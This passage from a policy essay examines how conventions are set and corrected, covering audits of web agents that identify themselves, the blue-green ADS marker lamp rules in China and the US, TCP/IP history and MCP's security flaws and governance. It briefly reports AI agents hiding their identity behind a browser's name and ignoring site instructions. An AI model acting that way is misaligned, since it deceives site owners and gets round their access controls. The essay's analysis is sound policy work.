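An independent auditor could measure how much success an agent loses by identifying itself by sending the same agent to the same sites in three forms: undeclared, declared by name, and declared with a signature. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues suggest the signed version as a follow-up to their census. If the true success rates were 60% and 85%, detecting the difference would take about 50 tasks in each form. If they were 80% and 85%, it would take about 900.

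An audit using undeclared agents is awkward because the auditor would have to send agents that don't identify themselves, which is the behaviour it is investigating. Site owners could agree to take part without knowing when the visits would come, then report which visits they had recognised as automated. This would give the first decent estimate of how often sites detect undeclared agents.

A second audit would test the companies that make the agents. Auditors could run ordinary-looking sites that bar agents from some pages, ask them to pause and offer forms that reach nobody. If every page carried a different code, as in Chen's experiment, auditors could trace a visit to a company whatever name its agent used. They would need to repeat the test without warning every few months, because agents' behaviour can change. During Chen's study, Anthropic's software began to follow one instruction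 about stored pages that it had previously ignored.

If signed agents completed nearly as many tasks as hidden ones, makers would gain little by hiding their agents, and the convention could probably survive with light enforcement. If the gap in completion rates stayed near 25 points and sites caught only a few hidden agents in a hundred, more makers would probably reinterpret the rules, as OpenAI has, or send a browser's name, as xAI has. Site owners would then do better to focus on limits that apply to every visitor, such as a cap on requests or a confirmation before each booking.

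## Can a convention be corrected after it has spread?

OpenAI dropped its promise about robots.txt by rewriting a page of documentation. Conventions that people have learned, or that makers have built into hardware, are probably harder to change. The harder they are to change, the stronger the case for waiting before agreeing on them. The histories of a coloured lamp on self-driving cars, the protocols behind the internet and a newer protocol for AI agents give some idea of how hard such changes are.

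### How a lamp for self-driving cars reached cars that need a driver

The ADS marker lamp is a blue-green lamp on the outside of a car, showing that an automated driving system is in control. *智驾小蓝灯要“变色”了* (2026), an article from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer (经济观察网), traces the idea to a Mercedes-Benz concept car of 2015. In 2019 SAE recommended the colour in its document J3134, so that people could tell automated vehicles from ordinary ones.

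SAE also sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, software does all the driving in certain conditions, and the driver can look away until the car signals them to take over. SAE's lamp therefore makes sense from Level 3 upwards.

With permission from California and Nevada, Mercedes tested turquoise lamps there between 2023 and 2025 to signal self-driving mode on cars with Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. In China, Li Auto had already launched the L9, the country's first mass-produced car with such a lamp, in August 2022. XPeng, Xiaomi, Aito, NIO and BYD followed. By July 2026, more than ten brands fitted the lamps, on cars costing from about 100,000 yuan to around a million, according to 汉中发布's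 *智驾“小蓝灯”或被禁用？* (2026), a repost of a state television report.

Almost all of these cars still needed the driver's attention. Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026) found that the vast majority had only advanced Level 2 systems. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had Level 2 assistance, according to an official figure in 张's *“智驾小蓝灯”被叫停？* (2026), while the first Level 3 models had only begun to drive in certain areas.

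Zhang Xiang, who heads the secretariat of an international transport technology association, thinks makers fitted the lamps mainly for marketing. Zhang said in 商业观察杂志社's *小蓝灯停了L3近了 智驾标准配套工作持续完善* (2026), an article from a Chinese business magazine, that the lamps were also a hint to other drivers to give way.

### Why a lamp loses its meaning

A lamp is informative if it is lit exactly when a certain condition holds. Once Level 2 cars use the lamp too, someone who sees it can't tell whether the person behind the wheel still has to watch the road.

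Suppose 300,000 Level 2 cars and 10,000 Level 3 cars carry the lamp, and each has it lit for the same number of hours. Only about 3% of lit lamps would then be on cars in which nobody has to watch the road. A police officer who saw a driver reading a phone behind a lit lamp could hardly tell from the lamp whether the law allowed it.

The meaning could recover if more Level 3 cars came onto the road, but it would take 2.7 million of them to make the lamp right nine times out of ten. Switching off the lamps on Level 2 cars works much faster:

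| Level 2 lamps switched off | Chance that a lit lamp is right | Level 3 cars needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2,700,000 |
| 90% | 25% | 270,000 |
| 99% | 77% | 27,000 |

Carmakers had little reason to hold back, because each could use the lamp to make its own cars look more advanced. The damage to the lamp's meaning fell on everyone, including companies with real Level 3 systems. The maker of a web agent has a similar incentive when it gains by having its agent identify itself as a browser.

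According to 汉中发布, some drivers also misread the lamp, believing that the carmaker is responsible for the driving whenever it is lit. At Level 2, the driver is always responsible. This mistake is probably more dangerous than a bystander's, because it could lead the driver to stop watching the road.

### How China took the lamp back

Chinese rules never permitted the lamps. The national lighting standard, GB 4785, allows only white, red, yellow and amber lights on the outside of ordinary vehicles. In 2021, a year before the L9 went on sale, officials drafted a standard with a clause that would have reserved the lamps for Level 3 and above. Gasgoo reports that the final version, published in 2024, left the clause out.

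From 27 July 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology stopped approving new passenger cars with the lamps. Two days later, China's automotive standards institute explained that the lamps could dazzle people at night, and that other drivers were more likely to cut in front of cars using them or follow too closely. A vice-president of NIO agreed that some of the lamps were brighter than tail lamps.

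Reserving the lamp for Level 3 doesn't obviously solve the second problem. If people cut in because they expect software to brake for them, they have the same reason to do it to a Level 3 car. 申 (2026) reports in *中国汽车标准化研究院：“小蓝灯”滥用存隐患 相关国标修订已启动* that the institute also acknowledged that United Nations working groups still disagree about the lamp's safety benefits and risks.

On 20 October the ministry published a draft that would make the lamps legal, under stricter conditions. Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) summarises the main ones:

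- cars with Level 3 or higher systems may carry blue-green lamps, and other cars may not;
- the lamps must come on automatically with the system and stay on while it is active;
- they must be off whenever the car is operating at Level 2 or below;
- drivers cannot switch them on or off by hand.

This follows the principle that a lit lamp should mean responsibility for driving has been transferred. Wang Yu, of an association of Chinese productivity centres, argued for that principle in August. In Apsoto汽车社区's *智驾“小蓝灯”将成为历史，新国标拟启用专用光色* (2026), Wang describes the lamp as a notice of responsibility rather than a display of features.

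The ministry is taking comments until 19 December 2026 and proposes that the standard take effect on 1 January 2028. It has not said what should happen to the cars that already carry the lamps, which number in the hundreds of thousands according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal*. *“小蓝灯”乱象被规范 智驾ADS标志灯迎来新国标* (2026), from the news site Jiemian (界面新闻), reports that the industry mostly expects carmakers to disable or change the lamps through software updates, and perhaps to compensate owners.

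The hardware has been fairly easy to correct. A lighting supplier told Gasgoo that the order would have little effect on its business, because makers only need to leave the part out of new designs. Companies that made special LEDs for the lamps may lose their investment, but most invested little. It is harder to know how long people will remember the old meaning. The new colour may help a little, since most of the Level 2 lamps were closer to blue, though few people will notice the difference from across a road.

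This episode counts against waiting to set a rule. China had no rule for the lamps for years, and in that time carmakers established a misleading signal. The 2021 clause would probably have prevented this if officials had kept and enforced it. However, the ministry could stop new cars with a single order because it approves every model before sale, and nobody has that power over web agents.

The draft could also make a different correction harder. According to *官方定调L2禁用智驾“小蓝灯”* (黄, 2026), an article for the business outlet Yicai, it would stop vehicle lamps from showing text or expressive faces. That would probably rule out at least two of the three displays tested in Nottingham, which included the words "giving way". If later trials found that such messages helped pedestrians, China would have to change its standard again before anyone could use them. Several companies that helped with the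 preparatory research, including BYD, make cars that would have to follow the standard.

### The American proposal

Three days after China's draft, NHTSA proposed allowing the lamps in the United States. The proposal would amend the federal vehicle lighting standard, FMVSS 108, and draws on SAE's J3134. Its specification is narrower than China's in some respects:

- The lamps are cyan and shine steadily, without flashing.
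- A vehicle has four to eight of them, with one or two at the front, at the rear and on each side.
- Each is at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground and visually separate from other lights.
- A single front or rear lamp sits on the vehicle's centreline, while a pair must match in height and spacing.
- They all come on together, and only while the system is driving and nobody in the vehicle is expected to watch the road.
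- The vehicle may not carry extra cyan lights.

The lamps would be optional, and Garner-Bunch (2026) notes in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that driverless trucks could use them too. The US government published the proposal in the Federal Register on 26 October. *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* lists it as *Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, document number 2026-21794. Comments closed on 25 November, and the rule is still a proposal.

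NHTSA thinks that using the same lamps across vehicles may help people recognise how a vehicle is operating. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that the agency has not quantified any safety benefit and lacks the information to require the lamps on all automated vehicles. Its caution fits the evidence that a lamp showing only whether a vehicle is driving itself does little to help people cross the road.

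Critics have focused on the rest of the package, which would drop some requirements for indicator, hazard-light and headlamp controls in vehicles without manual driving controls. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, argues that these changes suit Tesla, whose Cybercab has no steering wheel. That is a fair reason to scrutinise them, but Zoox's taxi has no steering wheel either, and neither company gains much from the choice of lamp colour.

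NHTSA's timing is better than China's because it is setting the condition for using the lamp before many American cars have one. A maker of Level 2 systems would know from the start that its cars couldn't use the signal.

The United Nations is working on a similar regulation. A June draft specification from GTB, an association of vehicle-lighting experts, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory (*ADS marker lamps*, 2026). GTB's September draft regulation covers lamps only where makers choose to fit them, and tentatively states that countries may still ban their use. In July the working group was still asking governments whether the lamps should stay on when a vehicle is parked (*AV signalling*, 2026).

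The June draft would limit the intensity of a front lamp to 300 candela by day and 125 at night. These limits would reduce the glare that Chinese drivers complained about.

The differences between the three sets of rules affect manufacturers more than bystanders. The June draft sets a minimum height of 25 cm, so a lamp at 30 cm could pass under it and fail in the United States. China would let the lamp share a unit with an indicator or a daytime running light, whereas the American proposal would require it to be separate. But all three use roughly the same colour for roughly the same condition. A visitor from Beijing to Phoenix could apply what they had learned at home, as long as they had learned the right meaning from the older Chinese lamps.

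### A standard that came before any working system

ISO's network protocols of the 1980s, known as OSI, had official backing but lost to TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues explain that national delegations spent years writing complete specifications before anyone had built a working version. The delegations also had to reconcile many competing interests, and the resulting specifications were so complex that companies struggled to make compatible products.

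The IETF, which maintained the rival TCP/IP protocols, required proposals to come with working implementations and revised the proposals after people had tried them. By the early 1990s, many ISO committees were coordinating their work on OSI by email that ran over TCP/IP. Governments gradually stopped requiring OSI, though a few parts survive, such as the format of websites' digital certificates.

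This counts against writing detailed standards before anyone has tried them, but not against every early agreement. TCP/IP was itself an early standard, with specifications published in September 1981, when the internet's predecessor, ARPANET, was still a small research network. ARPANET's older protocol assumed a single uniform network and could not cope with radio and satellite links. ARPANET permanently disabled that protocol on 1 January 1983, so everyone had to use TCP/IP.

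ARPANET replaced its old protocol in less than a year and a half. By contrast, the IETF standardised IPv6, a successor to the internet's current addressing system, in 1998, and about half of internet users have it 28 years later. The two systems are not directly compatible, so early adopters paid for the change and still had to support the old system. The modern internet also lacks a central authority like the one that could switch off ARPANET's old protocol.

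### Adding security afterwards

The early users of TCP/IP were mostly academics who trusted each other, and the designers did little to protect the network against abuse. For example, a computer could not verify where a message came from. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected.

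Engineers had workable remedies for many of these problems by about 2000, but people were slow to adopt them. HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into addresses, was introduced in 2005 and still has adoption rates below 10%.

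Bucknall and colleagues attribute much of the delay to costs and incentives. Setting up HTTPS was expensive and notoriously difficult, while a small site paid almost nothing directly for staying unencrypted. With a safeguard such as DNSSEC, each organisation also gains little until others adopt it. HTTPS became widespread only after several things had changed:

- a service called Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates cheap and simple to obtain;
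- browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites;
- the American government required all its federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Robots.txt has followed much the same course. It was in use for more than 30 years without a reliable way to tell who was reading it, and Web Bot Auth is now meant to add one. Signing requests brings an agent little benefit while few sites check signatures, which sites have little reason to do while few agents sign. Companies that check signatures for many sites, as Cloudflare does, could help adoption as Let's Encrypt did, by sparing each site owner the work.

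The internet's designers could not easily add safeguards later, but that doesn't mean they should have built in every one at the start. Some early users considered strong protection futile as well as undesirable, and a more complicated TCP/IP might have failed to spread, as OSI did. The safest course may be to decide early on the few safeguards that need everyone's cooperation, such as a way to verify who sent a request, and leave the rest until people have experience.

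### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to outside tools through small programs called servers, is repeating this history much faster. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, four months after Anthropic released it. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

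The designers of the Model Context Protocol have revised it several times, and one revision shows how quickly an old method becomes hard to remove. In March 2025 they added an optional way for agents to get permission to use restricted servers, but it relied on a registration method that many server developers lacked the expertise to implement. A study that Bucknall and colleagues cite found at least one flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested, such as one that let an attacker intercept authorisation codes. Eight months later, the November 2025 version moved to a different method but kept the weaker one as a fallback, because too much existing software already depended on it.

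A second problem remains disputed. In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed that when an application starts an MCP server on the same computer, the official software passes the start-up command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the application's settings could therefore run any program. One proposed remedy, launching only verified servers, would have stopped every existing server of this kind from starting until its developers updated it.

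Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol assumes that the settings are trustworthy, and said that application developers should add their own safeguards. It did not cite the difficulty of changing the protocol as a reason, but each new server will make a change harder if anyone later decides that Anthropic was wrong.

### Who can change MCP?

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts software projects. Bucknall and colleagues examined its charters and found that a small group still controls the protocol:

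- Two lead maintainers have the final say over MCP, hold the role for life and are the only people who can propose changes to how it is governed.
- Six core maintainers make technical decisions.
- Eight companies are "platinum" members of the foundation, and each appoints one person to its governing board. They are Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
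- The charter allows no more than eight platinum members.
- "Gold" members share one seat on the board, and lower tiers have none.
- For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter.

At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints many of the leaders, and twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove one. In practice the IETF is less open than these rules suggest, because large companies pay staff to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

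Concentrated control might make correction easier, since two people can agree on a security fix faster than a large assembly can. Bucknall and colleagues accept this possibility and don't allege that anyone has abused the arrangement. But concentrated control helps only if the people in charge want the fix. A company whose products depend on the old design may not want it, and outsiders have no formal way to overrule that company. They can copy the software and start a rival protocol, but most of the companies that might support one already back MCP.

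The owner of the small booking site can decide whether to offer an MCP server, but has no vote on what agents may assume when they use it.

### What makes a convention easier to correct

When makers and regulators write a convention, they can prepare for mistakes, for example by making it optional at first, as NHTSA proposes for the cyan lamp. If the lamp encouraged people to cut in, the agency could withdraw it without having forced anyone to buy it. But people could infer very little from the absence of a cyan light, because a driverless car without the lamp would also be legal.

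Version numbers help software change gradually. Each version of the MCP specification is identified by its date, so developers can tell which rules a program follows, and old and new versions can run side by side for a time. But attackers can exploit old versions that a system still accepts, so version numbers work best when old versions also have a cutoff date. Pedestrians can't check which edition of the standard a car's lamps follow, so regulators who change a lamp's meaning should also clearly change its appearance.

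An expiry date means that someone has to review the evidence again. When China stopped approving cars with the lamps, Geely and BYD received the first certificates for managing the safety of driver-assistance systems, which expire on 27 July 2029. The American exemption for beacons on driverless trucks lasts five years. Companies that want to continue will have to apply again in both cases, whereas critics of a permanent rule must persuade a regulator to reopen it. Expiry dates suit permissions better than signals that millions of people have learned, because letting a familiar signal lapse would confuse them.

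Regulators can also plan revisions without setting an expiry date. In November 2026 seven parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, asked the United Nations forum to authorise work on amending its first global rules for automated driving, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The forum had approved those rules five months earlier.

Keeping a convention small limits how much people have to relearn. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes how the IETF's AI Preferences group leaves crawler authentication to the group behind Web Bot Auth. If Web Bot Auth's signatures prove faulty, engineers can replace them without asking every publisher to state its preferences again. A similarly small convention for the marker lamp would specify only its colour and when to light it, while the height and number of lamps could vary.

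Testing a convention before mandating it keeps mistakes small. Aurora's first waiver for its cab-mounted beacons lasted three months and did not cover tankers or trucks pulling two or three trailers. According to *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?*, the company then asked for a longer exemption that would include those vehicles. But a trial is of limited use if nobody collects the right evidence. Mercedes tested its turquoise lamps in two states for about two years, and NHTSA still doesn't know enough to say whether every automated vehicle should have them.
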